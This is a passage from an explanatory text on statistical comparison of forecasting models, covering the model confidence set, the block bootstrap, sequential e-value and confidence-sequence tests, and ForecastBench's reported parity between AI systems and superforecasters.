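In the first round, the largest pairwise difference is between D and A, at (2.31 − 2.00)/0.10 = 3.1 standard errors. The distance statistic compares D with the overall mean of 2.15. Both tests reject at the 10% level, so the procedure removes D. In the second round, the largest difference is between C and A, and both tests reject again, so the procedure removes C. A and B differ by only 0.8 standard errors, so the procedure stops and the 90% MCS contains A and B.

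At the 5% level, the second test doesn't reject, so the 95% MCS contains A, B and C. An ordinary test between A and C alone would have given a p-value of 0.03. The second-round p-value is higher because the test accounts for picking the largest difference among three models.

With a quarter of the data and the same averages, every standard error would double. The range statistic in the first round would then be 1.55, with a p-value of 0.41, and all four models would stay in the set.

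The rule does not always start by removing the model with the highest average loss. Suppose D's losses were so erratic that its differences from the other models had a standard error of 0.20. Its largest pairwise statistic would then be 1.55, while C's would still be 2.2. After a rejection, the evaluator would have to remove C first, although D had the higher average loss, because the procedure removes models according to the evidence that they are worse, and this evidence is weaker for D.

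### MCS p-values

An evaluator can calculate an MCS p-value for every model instead of running the procedure separately for each confidence level. To do this, the evaluator keeps eliminating models until only one is left, regardless of the test results. A model's MCS p-value is the highest p-value from all the tests up to and including the one at which it is eliminated. The last model has an MCS p-value of 1.

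Hansen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a table of hypothetical p-values. These are its first eight models in order of elimination, with their membership in each set added.

| Model | p-value of the test | MCS p-value | In the 95% MCS? | In the 90% MCS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | No |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 3rd | 0.02 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 4th | 0.03 | 0.04 | No | No |
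| 5th | 0.07 | 0.07 | Yes | No |
| 6th | 0.04 | 0.07 | Yes | No |
| 7th | 0.11 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| 8th | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

At the 5% level, the first four tests reject and the fifth, with a p-value of 0.07, does not. The procedure stops there and keeps the fifth model and all later ones. The sixth model is kept even though its own test has a p-value of 0.04, because the procedure stops before that test. Its MCS p-value is therefore 0.07, the highest p-value in the first six tests.

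At the 10% level, the first six tests reject and the seventh doesn't, so the set contains the seventh model and all those after it. A 75% MCS would start with the eighth model, because a model stays in the set if its MCS p-value is at least the significance level.

In the four-model example, the range statistic gives MCS p-values of 0.01 for D, 0.07 for C, 0.42 for B and 1 for A. The last model remaining always gets a value of 1, even if all the models are equally good, so A's value does not mean that A is certainly the best model.

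### The block bootstrap

The example used p-values for models with equal standard errors and equal correlations. Real models rarely have either, and the distribution of the largest t-statistic depends on all the correlations between the models. The bootstrap estimates this distribution without a formula. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2010) describe the steps in *Appendix*, the supplement to their article.

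1. Choose a block length l. Draw a random starting period and take l consecutive periods, going back to the first period if the block runs past the end of the data. Draw more blocks until the resample has as many periods as the original data.
2. Repeat this B times, for example 1,000, and save the list of periods in each resample. Use the same lists for every model and in every round of the procedure.
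3. For each resample, calculate every model's average loss and subtract that model's average loss in the original data.
4. Use the variation of these deviations across resamples to estimate the standard errors, then calculate the test statistic from the original data.
5. Calculate the same statistic for each resample, using the deviations instead of the average losses.
6. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this statistic is at least as large as the one from the original data. (The supplement prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the main article has it right.)
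7. If the p-value is below the significance level, remove the worst model and repeat steps 4 to 6 for the others.

Using the same periods for all models preserves the correlation between their losses, so the comparison is paired. It also saves time, because every later round needs only the averages and deviations from step 3.

For example, models A and B from earlier sections have average losses of 6.25 and 7.25 over eight periods. Suppose the block length is 2 and the random starting periods are 4, 8, 4 and 6. The resample then consists of periods 4, 5, 8, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Model A's average loss in the resample is 7.25 and model B's is 8.50, so their deviations are 1.00 and 1.25, a difference of −0.25.

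Subtracting the original averages is called recentring. Without it, the difference in this resample would be −1.25, and the differences in all the resamples would be spread around the observed difference of −1.00. The resampled differences have to be spread around zero because the test uses them to estimate how much the difference would vary if the models were equally good.

Blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring periods, except where one block ends and the next begins. If the blocks are too short, the bootstrap misses some of this dependence, and if they are too long, the data contain too few separate blocks. For forecasts several steps ahead, the blocks should be at least as long as the horizon because the errors overlap. White instead used blocks of random length, averaging two days in the stock market example.

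The best block length is hard to estimate when there are many models, so Hansen and colleagues suggest trying several. They did this for 19 monthly forecasts of US inflation. For consumer prices from 1970 to 1983, the 75% MCS contained the same seven models with block lengths of 6, 9 and 12 months. The 90% MCS changed by only one model, whose MCS p-value was 0.099 with six-month blocks, just below the 0.10 needed for inclusion, but 0.121 with nine-month blocks and 0.139 with twelve-month blocks.

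The number of resamples also matters in such borderline cases. If the true bootstrap p-value is 0.10, the estimate from 1,000 resamples has a standard error of about 0.009. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* used 5,000 resamples, which reduces the standard error to about 0.004. Its software chose the block length, subject to a minimum of three days.

### Why the set should contain the best models

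In large samples, a 90% MCS contains all the best models with at least 90% probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C and D are worse. As the sample grows, the t-statistics for C and D against the better models grow, so the tests keep rejecting until both have been removed. As long as C or D is in the set, the worst-looking model will almost certainly be one of them.

The first test that could eliminate A or B is therefore the one that compares only these two. Its null hypothesis is true, so the test wrongly rejects it in at most about 10% of samples. If the test doesn't reject, the procedure stops with both models in the set.

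This is also why the errors don't add up over many rounds. Before the test of A against B, a rejection is correct and removes a worse model. After that test, there is another round only if the test falsely rejected. Errors do add up if we run all 45 pairwise tests on ten models, because every test of two equally good models is another chance of a false rejection.

If there is only one best model, then with enough data the set contains that model and no others with a probability close to 100%, because the procedure never removes the last model. If there are several best models, a 90% MCS can leave out one of them in up to 10% of samples, however large the sample is. Corradi and Distaso propose an alternative for which the probability of leaving out a best model falls to zero as the sample grows.

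The argument is weaker for small samples, where one of the best models may be at risk of removal while a worse model is still in the set. Hansen and colleagues offer a proof for this case, based on a limit on the chance that any one test rejects and leads to the removal of one of the best models. But this limit applies to a set of models chosen in advance, whereas the procedure uses the same data to choose each set and to test it. A best model might be at risk in several possible sets, and the proof doesn't add up these risks. Large samples avoid this problem because the first set in which a best model is at risk is almost always the set of best models.

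### Assumptions

For the bootstrap version, Hansen and colleagues make assumptions similar to those of the Diebold-Mariano test, but for every pair of models. Each loss differential must be stationary, its dependence over time must fade quickly enough, and extreme values must not be too common. Stationarity is implausible if the evaluator re-estimates the models on an expanding window, so Hansen and colleagues used a rolling window for their inflation models.

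The loss differentials must also have positive variance. This rules out entering the same forecast twice under different names and causes problems with nested models, as it does in the Diebold-Mariano test. Hansen and colleagues advise caution whenever forecasts depend on estimated coefficients.

Researchers can also build a model confidence set without held-out data, using criteria such as AIC on the full sample. AIC is normally used to pick a single model, with no measure of how uncertain the choice is. Hansen and colleagues built confidence sets this way for 25 regressions that explain the US federal funds rate from 1979 to 2006. The data ruled out regressions without the previous quarter's interest rate but did little to separate the rest. An evaluator who agrees with Diebold that holding out data is wasteful can therefore still use the method.

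### Why the test and the elimination rule must match

As Hansen and colleagues point out, a test can show that some models differ without showing which one is worse. For example, an evaluator could combine all the differences between models into one statistic with a chi-squared distribution. Several small differences might add up to a significant result even if none was significant by itself, and removing the model with the highest average loss would then be a guess.

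To remove a model safely after such a test, the evaluator would first have to test the smaller groups within the rejected group. Ten models form 1,013 groups of two or more, although groups within an accepted group don't need to be tested. This test also requires estimates of all the variances and covariances, and 100 models have 4,950 of them.

The range and distance statistics avoid this problem because the removed model is the one with the largest t-statistic. A model that is among the best has an expected loss no higher than any other model's, so it can produce a large positive t-statistic only by chance. The probability that it is removed this way is no greater than the probability that the test would reject if all the models had equal expected losses. Hansen and colleagues call this property coherency. Under an unsuitable rule, such as removing the model with the most variable losses,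 D's poor results could lead to A's removal.

### What it means to cover the best models

When several models tie for best, a set can "contain the best" in more than one sense. Kim and Ramdas (2025) distinguish three kinds of coverage in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*. Suppose again that A and B are the best models and that the sample is large. A 90% MCS contains both in 90% of samples and only one in the other 10%. If A and B are equally likely to be removed, the probabilities are as follows.

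| Kind of coverage | What the set must contain | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one of the best models | 100% |
| Pointwise | Any particular one of the best models | 95% |
| Uniform | All of the best models | 90% |

The MCS aims for uniform coverage, the strictest of the three. Someone who needs only one good model may not need coverage this strict and would prefer a smaller set. Kim and Ramdas say that the MCS tends to be very large in practice and is extremely slow to compute.

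Their own method is designed for pointwise coverage and tests each model separately. To test model C, the evaluator splits the data in half and uses one half to find the rival that looks best compared with C. The evaluator then runs a one-sided test on the other half to check whether C is significantly worse than this rival. The set contains every model that its test does not find significantly worse than its rival.

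This method needs no correction for the number of rivals. If C is one of the best models, no rival has a lower expected loss, so the test on the other half is valid whichever rival the evaluator chose. However, choosing the rival and testing C against it each use only half of the data. The theory also assumes independent observations, which suits a benchmark of unrelated questions better than a series of monthly forecasts.

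## What does it mean that a model is in the confidence set?

A model stays in the confidence set when the data don't rule it out as one of the best. This doesn't show that the model is good. Hansen and colleagues note that models remain "until proven inferior", so a set may include some poor ones. In *MCSET*, a module for the statistics program Stata, Baum and Otero describe the main output as a set of models rather than a single "winner".

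The 90% describes the procedure, as it does for a confidence interval, so nobody can tell from one set whether it contains all the best models.

### What survived among 25 interest-rate regressions

Hansen and colleagues fitted 25 regressions for the federal funds rate, the US central bank's main interest rate, to 112 quarters of data. Twenty-four of them used two predictors chosen from inflation, the output gap, the unemployment gap and labour costs. Half of those 24 also included the previous quarter's interest rate, and the 25th regression used that rate alone. The loss measured how well each regression fitted the full sample, with a penalty for extra coefficients, so the comparison did not test forecasts.

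| Criterion | Penalty | Regressions in the 90% set | Regressions in the 75% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, corrected for overfitting | Smallest | 13 | 13 |
| AIC | Larger | 13 | 11 |
| Schwarz criterion | Largest | 10 | 7 |

The 12 regressions without the previous quarter's interest rate all had MCS p-values of 0.01 or less, so the evidence against them was strong.

The regression with only the previous quarter's rate survived under all three criteria, but in one of the other survivors the estimated response to inflation was seven standard errors from zero. The first regression's survival therefore does not mean that inflation adds nothing. It probably stayed because the procedure adjusts for comparisons among 25 models, and because this version is conservative when one model is nested in another. As with the Diebold-Mariano test, a failure to reject does not show that the survivors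 are equally good.

A regression with an MCS p-value of 0.89 stays in the set at any significance level up to 89%. The p-value is not the probability that the regression is the best model. Under AIC, six regressions have p-values of 0.89 or more, and all 25 p-values add up to about 7.8. If only one model could be best, the probabilities would add up to 1. A researcher who wants those probabilities needs a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior probability for each model.

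The result applies only to these 25 regressions. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that central bankers almost surely use more information than a simple model can summarise. A regression that included more of that information might fit better than every model in the confidence set.

### Wrong models in simulated sets

Hansen and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew that the target depended on only one of six predictors, and that predictor explained half of the target's variance. They compared 12 regressions in 10,000 samples of each size. The table shows how often some of these regressions were in the 90% set under the Schwarz criterion.

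| Regression | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right predictor alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One wrong predictor, correlation of 0.3 with the right one | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One wrong predictor, correlation of 0.9 with the right one | 88% | 49% | 0% |
| All six predictors, with correlations of 0.9 | 40% | 24% | 1% |

The set almost always contained the right regression. But with 50 observations and highly correlated predictors, it also contained a wrong one in 88% of samples, so the wrong one's membership was almost no evidence in its favour. Its absence would have been much stronger evidence against it.

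### The 2014 correction

Some of the original evidence for the model confidence set is unreliable. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”* that a programming error affected their first set of simulations and their application to inflation forecasts. Niels Aka, a master's student, found the error while replicating the simulations.

The intended test used the largest t-statistic, which measures how much worse than average the worst-looking model is. The program instead used the smallest, which measures how much better than average the best-looking model is, but it still removed the worst-looking model after a rejection. One model's good results could therefore cause the program to remove another model despite little evidence against it. Hansen and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make the set miss the best models too often in small samples.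 Their comparison of block lengths used the same inflation application, so readers should disregard its set sizes and p-values too.

The error did not affect the interest-rate regressions or the simulations in the table above, which used a range statistic and its corresponding elimination rule. Hansen and colleagues recomputed the affected results with both methods they had originally described. The distance statistic was conservative and left relatively large sets, while the range statistic gave smaller sets that still had proper coverage. Hansen and colleagues now recommend the range statistic.

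### A noisy model can outlast a better one

The main objection to the method is that a model with very variable losses is hard to eliminate. Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | Average loss | Difference from A | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | | | |
| B | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| C | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.38 to 1.18 |

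The difference between B and C also has a standard error of 0.40. The range statistic comes from the comparison of A and B. It is 0.20/0.06 = 3.3, with a p-value of about 0.002, so the procedure removes B. A and C differ by one standard error, with a p-value of 0.32, so both stay, even in the 75% set. The procedure keeps C rather than B, even though C has the highest average loss of the three.

This makes sense if the question is which model might be best. We can conclude from the data that B is worse than A, but C could still be better than A. The set is a poor guide, though, to which models are safe to use. B's expected loss is unlikely to be more than 0.32 above A's, but C's could be 1.18 above it. Someone who can't use A might sensibly choose B. B and C differ by only half a standard error, so both would have stayed in the set if A had not been a candidate.

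Hansen and colleagues regard large sets as a strength of the method, because a set should be large when the data contain too little information to separate good models from bad ones. This reasoning holds when the record is short or the losses are noisy, but the size of the set also depends on how well the test uses the data. In this example, the distance statistic would keep all three models. The test compares every model with the overall average of 2.20, which C's noise affects. B's distance from that average is zero and C's is about 0.75 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.5. This larger set therefore includes both A and B, even though the data clearly separate them.

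Leaving out the standard errors doesn't solve the problem. Hansen and colleagues left them out for the interest-rate regressions, so the procedure removed the regression with the worst score first. In the example, C would be removed first if the test rejected. But C's noise would also raise the critical value, so the test would not reject and all three models would stay in the set.

They also mention a looser standard that limits the chance of several false removals rather than even one. It would produce smaller sets, but these would no longer contain all the best models with the stated probability. A simpler remedy is to publish each model's average loss differential from the leading model, with a confidence interval, next to its MCS p-value. Readers could then see whether a model stayed because it was good or because its losses were noisy.

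### What tick marks can hide

Researchers often report only whether each model is in the set. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* compares 13 models that forecast value-at-risk and expected shortfall for IBM shares on 3,513 days. It uses the same two confidence levels as Hansen and colleagues, 90% and 75%. One tick means a model is in the 90% set only, and two ticks mean it is in both sets.

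A model gets two ticks if its MCS p-value is 0.25 or more, so two ticks are not strong evidence that it is one of the best models. The 75% set is smaller only because it allows a higher risk of leaving out one of the best models.

The number of ticks also depends on how much information the data contain.

| Tail level | Expected days beyond the value-at-risk | Models in the 90% set | Their average losses | Lowest average loss of a removed model |
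|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 176 | 5 | 1.097 to 1.124 | 1.163 |
| 2.5% | 88 | 5 | 1.372 to 1.411 | 1.450 |
| 1% | 35 | 9 | 1.769 to 1.925 | 1.892 |
| 0.5% | 18 | 10 | 2.054 to 2.302 | 2.734 |

At the 5% level, a gap of 0.066 from the leading model was enough for removal, but at the 0.5% level a model with a gap of 0.248 got two ticks. The losses are on different scales at different tail levels, but the model probably got those ticks mainly because only about 18 days carried much information about the most extreme losses. GARCH-t has ticks only at the 0.5% level. The data there may be too weak to rule it out, so the ticks don't show that it is especially good at forecasting extreme losses.

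The row for the 1% level has an example of the main objection. The procedure kept GAS in the 90% set with an average loss of 1.925 but removed GARCH-t, which had a lower average loss of 1.892. The estimate of how far GAS was behind the leading model must have been less certain than the estimate for GARCH-t.

A model can also get two ticks despite an obvious fault. At the 0.5% level, losses should have exceeded the Realized GARCH-t model's value-at-risk on about 18 days, but they did so on 38. The model still got two ticks because the procedure compares models with each other and does not check whether any is well calibrated. The paper reports calibration checks separately.

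The paper's three new models have two ticks at every tail level, but so does a competing model, CARE RV-RQ. The new models had lower average losses than CARE RV-RQ at all four levels, but the ticks don't show whether luck could explain the differences. Checking that would require confidence intervals for the differences.

### Separate sets for calm and crisis

Two models may be equally good on average because each is better at a different time. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, propose sorting the losses by the state of the economy when the forecaster made each forecast, then building a separate confidence set for each state. The states must not overlap, and the forecaster has to know the current state to use the result.

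Their example has two models of market volatility. One assumes normally distributed shocks to returns, and the other assumes heavier tails. The true shocks are normal in calm periods and heavy-tailed in crises, so each model is wrong part of the time.

Suppose the normal model's expected loss is 0.2 lower than the heavy-tailed model's on each of 320 calm days and 0.8 higher on each of 80 crisis days. The average differential over all 400 days is zero, so the ordinary procedure keeps both models. If the daily differentials are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 2 on crisis days, the average differential in each state is 3.6 standard errors from zero. The conditional procedure therefore keeps only the normal model for calm days and only the heavy-tailed model for crisis days.

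Giacomini and White's conditional test, which combines the evidence from both states, would also reject equal accuracy here, mostly because of the 384 calm days rather than the 16 crisis days. Their decision rule would then choose the heavy-tailed model for crises, although its advantage there would be only 1.6 standard errors. The conditional procedure would instead keep both models for crises at the 90% level. Bauer and Kazak argue that testing each state separately prevents choices based on such weak evidence.

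The drawback is that each set uses only part of the data, and crises are usually rare. The error rate also applies to each state separately. If two 90% sets are independent and each contains all the best models exactly 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. Bauer and Kazak also assume that the ranking of the models within a state doesn't change over time, so they would need another method if the best model changed from one crisis to the next.

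### Several horizons at once

A researcher who builds a separate set for each forecast horizon faces a similar problem. According to *Horizon confidence sets*, a researcher who ignores the number of horizons may wrongly remove too many models and end up with a smaller set than the data justify.

In *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, Quaedvlieg (2021) instead tests all horizons together and extends the model confidence set to such comparisons. A model has uniform superior predictive ability if it is better at every horizon, and average superior predictive ability if its advantages at some horizons outweigh its disadvantages at others. If model A's expected loss is lower than B's by 0.3 and 0.2 at the first two horizons but higher by 0.1 at the third, A is superior on average but not uniformly.

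The test of uniform superiority uses the smallest Diebold-Mariano statistic across the horizons, with the sign chosen so that positive values favour A. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, found "massive size distortions" in Quaedvlieg's version and showed that the critical value should come from the standard normal distribution. To see why, suppose A is much better than B at one horizon and exactly equal to it at another. The smallest statistic is then almost always the one from the second horizon, which is approximately normal, so a one-sided 5% test needs a critical value of 1.64. If the two statistics were independent, a critical value calculated as though the models were equal at both horizons would be only 0.76, and the test would wrongly find A better at both horizons in 22% of samples.

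Monschang and colleagues repeated one of Quaedvlieg's applications and found inconclusive evidence on uniform superiority. Their criticism concerns the test for two forecasts, so it does not prove that the confidence sets have the same fault. But anyone who uses the uniform version to build a set should check its error rate first.

### Averaging the survivors

When several models remain in the confidence set, a forecaster can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. If two unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 0.75.

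Removing the models outside the confidence set before averaging may or may not help. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 2. If their errors are uncorrelated, their equal-weighted average has an error variance of 0.75, so the worse forecast is worth including. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the average is 1.10, and the better forecast alone would be more accurate. The model confidence set is based on each model's own losses, not on what the model adds to an average, so it can exclude a useful forecast.

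Samuels and Sekkel tested the idea on US output, employment, industrial production, housing starts and inflation in *Forecasting with Many Models* (2013), whose journal version, *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*, appeared in 2017. They built 126 models for each variable, each with a different economic or financial predictor. They estimated the models on 40 quarters of data, used the next 20 quarters to decide which ones to keep, and then moved both windows forward. They compared the average forecast of the models they kept with the average forecast of all 126.

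For forecasts one year ahead, averaging only the models left in the confidence set was generally more accurate than averaging all the models. The gains were largest when Samuels and Sekkel kept only models with MCS p-values above a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6. Before 1985, removing models lowered the mean squared error by roughly 30% for most variables and by more than 50% for output. The gains over the whole period were smaller, which they attribute to the economy becoming harder to predict after 1984.

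Samuels and Sekkel also tried keeping a fixed share of the models with the lowest past errors. This lowered the mean squared error by around 25%, but only if they discarded about 90% of the models. The confidence set worked well over a wider range of settings, which is useful because a forecaster doesn't know the best setting in advance. They chose their standard cut-off of 0.5 after seeing the results for all the other cut-offs, so their gains at 0.5 are probably somewhat optimistic.

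A cut-off of 0.5 also gives a 50% confidence set, which may well leave out some of the best models. The 20 quarters contain only five separate one-year periods, far too few for reliable tests of 126 models. In this application, the MCS p-value is better understood as a way to decide how many models to discard than as a measure of confidence.

In simulations with 50 predictors, removing models helped most when a few predictors were much more useful than the rest. Samuels and Sekkel expected no gain when all 50 were equally useful. Choosing models with the confidence set worked better than keeping a fixed share of them when the predictors were independent, but slightly worse than keeping the top 10% when the predictors had common causes, as predictors in economic data usually do. Removing models did little or nothing to improve Bayesian model averaging, which already gives very small weights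 to models that fit poorly.

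## Can a leaderboard be tested every time it is updated?

The tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. Many leaderboards change whenever a new outcome arrives, and readers can check every day whether the leader is significantly ahead. Repeated checks with an ordinary test produce false positives much more often than its nominal level suggests.

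Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and an evaluator runs a two-sided 5% test after each of several equal-sized batches of outcomes, stopping at the first significant result. If the batches are large and the loss differentials are independent, the chance of a false finding is as follows.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false finding | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 32% |

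Each new test gives the average loss difference another chance to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, even if the models are equally good. With unlimited tests, it eventually will be. The tests share data, so their error rates don't just add up. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a one-sided 5% t-test on 600 forecasts. With earlier tests after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts, it rejected a true null hypothesis 12% of the time.

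An evaluator who fixes the number of looks in advance can raise the critical value to 2.41 for five looks or 2.56 for ten. A leaderboard with no end date has no fixed number of looks, so it needs a method that stays valid however often people look.

### Betting against a forecaster

Henzi and Ziegel use a series of bets to test the hypothesis that forecaster P is at least as good as forecaster Q. A gambler who doubts the hypothesis starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each outcome, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's capital is then an **e-value**, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The gambler can therefore check the capital after every outcome and reject the hypothesis at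 the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20.

Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability has the lower expected score, so P is at least as good as Q unless the true probability lies on Q's side of the midpoint of the two forecasts, m = (p + q)/2. The gambler chooses a probability b on Q's side of m, and the bet multiplies the capital by b/m if the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Henzi and Ziegel often set b to a quarter of P's forecast plus three quarters of Q's, as in this example.

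| P | Q | Midpoint m | Gambler's b | Event happens? | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 55% | Yes | 0.55/0.50 = 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 15% | No | 0.85/0.80 = 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% | Yes | 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 | 1.34 |

Q did better on all three questions, but a capital of 1.34 is very weak evidence. If every question were like the first and Q's 60% were always the true probability, the capital would grow by about 1.5% per question and typically take around 200 questions to reach 20.

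This test requires no stationarity and no minimum sample size, but it tests a strict hypothesis, that P is at least as good on every question. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster A who is slightly better than forecaster B every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that B is always at least as good as A, even though B is clearly better overall.

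Being able to stop at any time also reduces the test's power. Henzi and Ziegel compared two ways of correcting a weather model's rain probabilities at four airports. For Brussels five days ahead, the Brier scores were 0.161 and 0.171. A one-sided Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0002, but the e-value was 17, just short of the 20 needed at the 5% level. In most of their comparisons, though, the Diebold-Mariano test and the e-value led to the same conclusion.

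### Confidence sequences

Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference between two forecasters. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability such as 95%, all contain their true values. The true value for each interval is the average expected difference up to that point, which may change as one forecaster improves.

For bounded differentials, their simplest interval after t questions is

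d̄ₜ ± (c/t) × √{(t + ρ) ln[(t + ρ)/(α²ρ)]}.

Here d̄ₜ is the average differential so far, and α is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The evaluator picks a positive ρ in advance to make the interval narrow at the sample size that matters most. For Brier scores, c = 1 always works. If the two forecasts, p and q, never differ by more than a known amount, c can be that amount, because once both forecasters have answered, the differential can take only two values, which are 2|p − q| apart.

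The next table uses c = 0.2 and ρ = 60. The ordinary interval assumes independent differentials with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest their bounds allow.

| Questions | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.039 | ±0.067 | 1.70 |
| 500 | ±0.018 | ±0.027 | 1.55 |
| 2,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.014 | 1.60 |

Suppose the average differential is −0.02 after 500 questions. The ordinary interval runs from −0.038 to −0.002, but the confidence sequence runs from −0.047 to 0.007, so someone who has been watching all along can't rule out equal skill. If the average stayed at −0.02, the confidence sequence would exclude zero after about 940 questions. The ordinary interval would exclude it after 385, but its 95% coverage holds only for someone who chose that sample size beforehand.

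The formula allows for the largest possible variance. Choe and Ramdas derive another version that uses the observed variance. Its intervals are usually narrower, but finding their limits requires a computer. They applied this version to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The Brier score of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website, was higher than that of the betting odds by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The e-value was 2,979, above the threshold of 40 that applies because a two-sided 5% test gives each direction half of the error rate.

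These guarantees depend on the bounds. Squared errors of quantities such as inflation have no natural limit, so rare large losses could reverse a ranking, as in Coelho's comparisons of tail forecasts. Choe and Ramdas offer an approximate large-sample version for unbounded scores.

Both methods are also simplest when each outcome arrives before the next forecast. For forecasts h steps ahead, Henzi and Ziegel divide the record into h interleaved series, multiply the factors within each series and average the products. This loses more power than a Diebold-Mariano test does at the same horizon. Choe and Ramdas call constructing a confidence sequence for the average differential at longer horizons a challenging open problem.

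### Model confidence sets that change over time

The model confidence set has the same weakness as other ordinary tests. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, simulated 49 forecasters with different biases and degrees of confidence over 1,000 periods. When they reran the procedure of Hansen, Lunde and Nason as the data came in, the 90% sets contained the best forecaster throughout in only about 80% of simulations.

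Their alternative runs a separate bet against each model for each of its rivals and averages the resulting capital. It removes a model from the 90% set when this average, corrected for the number of models, reaches 10. In 1,000 simulations the set always kept the best forecaster, so the method was more cautious than a 90% set requires. The set still held 8.4 forecasters on average at the end and was generally larger than the ordinary set.

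The evaluator has to decide whether the "best" model is the one that is best in every period, has the lowest average expected loss at every date, or has the lowest average up to today. A model that leaves the set can stay out permanently under the first two definitions, but it can return under the third. Arnold and colleagues used the third definition to compare nine methods of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. The weather service had changed its underlying model several times, and after the last major change, in February 2021, one method re-entered the set at some stations. A single test at the end could have missed this.

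Like the confidence sequences, these sets don't require stationary losses or a large sample, but the loss differentials must be bounded or have tails that aren't too heavy.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continually updated leaderboard of the same name, which compares AI systems with human forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. A new set of 500 yes-or-no questions is released every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from platforms where people bet on or estimate the chances of events, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices. The scores change every night as questions resolve.

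The main human reference is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 it had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the board (lower is better; Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). In spring 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds extrapolated the trend in AI scores in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

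In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and reported one-sided bootstrap p-values.

| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

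Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

None of the p-values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but this doesn't establish parity. If the alternative was that superforecasters are better, a p-value of 0.14 means that Google DeepMind's system trailed by about 1.1 standard errors. A 95% interval would then run from a lead of 0.9 standard errors to a deficit of 3.0. Cassi's would run from a lead of 1.7 to a deficit of 2.2. The announcement doesn't give the limits of the intervals. It reports only that many overlap substantially, which would be weak evidence of equality even if the intervals were narrow. The institute writes that the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority, that they may change as more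 questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

Repeated testing affects a claim that two systems are equally good differently from a claim that one is better. An evaluator who declares parity on the first night the test fails to reject may declare it too early, because a worse system can have a lucky run. A confidence sequence for the difference guards against this if the evaluator waits until the whole interval lies within a margin around zero set in advance.

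### How to compare scores on different questions

The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and all later systems answered none of the same questions. We therefore can't calculate a loss differential between these systems and the superforecasters on any question, and the paired tests in the earlier sections don't apply. ForecastBench instead adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

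For market questions, it adjusts a forecaster's squared error by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 30% and the event didn't happen, the market's loss is 0.09. A forecaster who said 20% has a loss of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. A forecaster who copies the price gets an adjusted score of zero.

For dataset questions, a regression estimates a constant for each forecaster and each question. Models that answered questions from several rounds link those rounds. Suppose superforecasters averaged 0.08 on the 2024 questions and a new system averages 0.13 on the 2026 questions. An older model answered both sets and averaged 0.10 and 0.16. The superforecasters beat it by 0.02 and the new system beats it by 0.03, so the estimate puts the new system 0.01 ahead, despite its higher raw score. If these two comparisons are independent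 and each has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the result is 0.014. A longer chain of models would increase it further.

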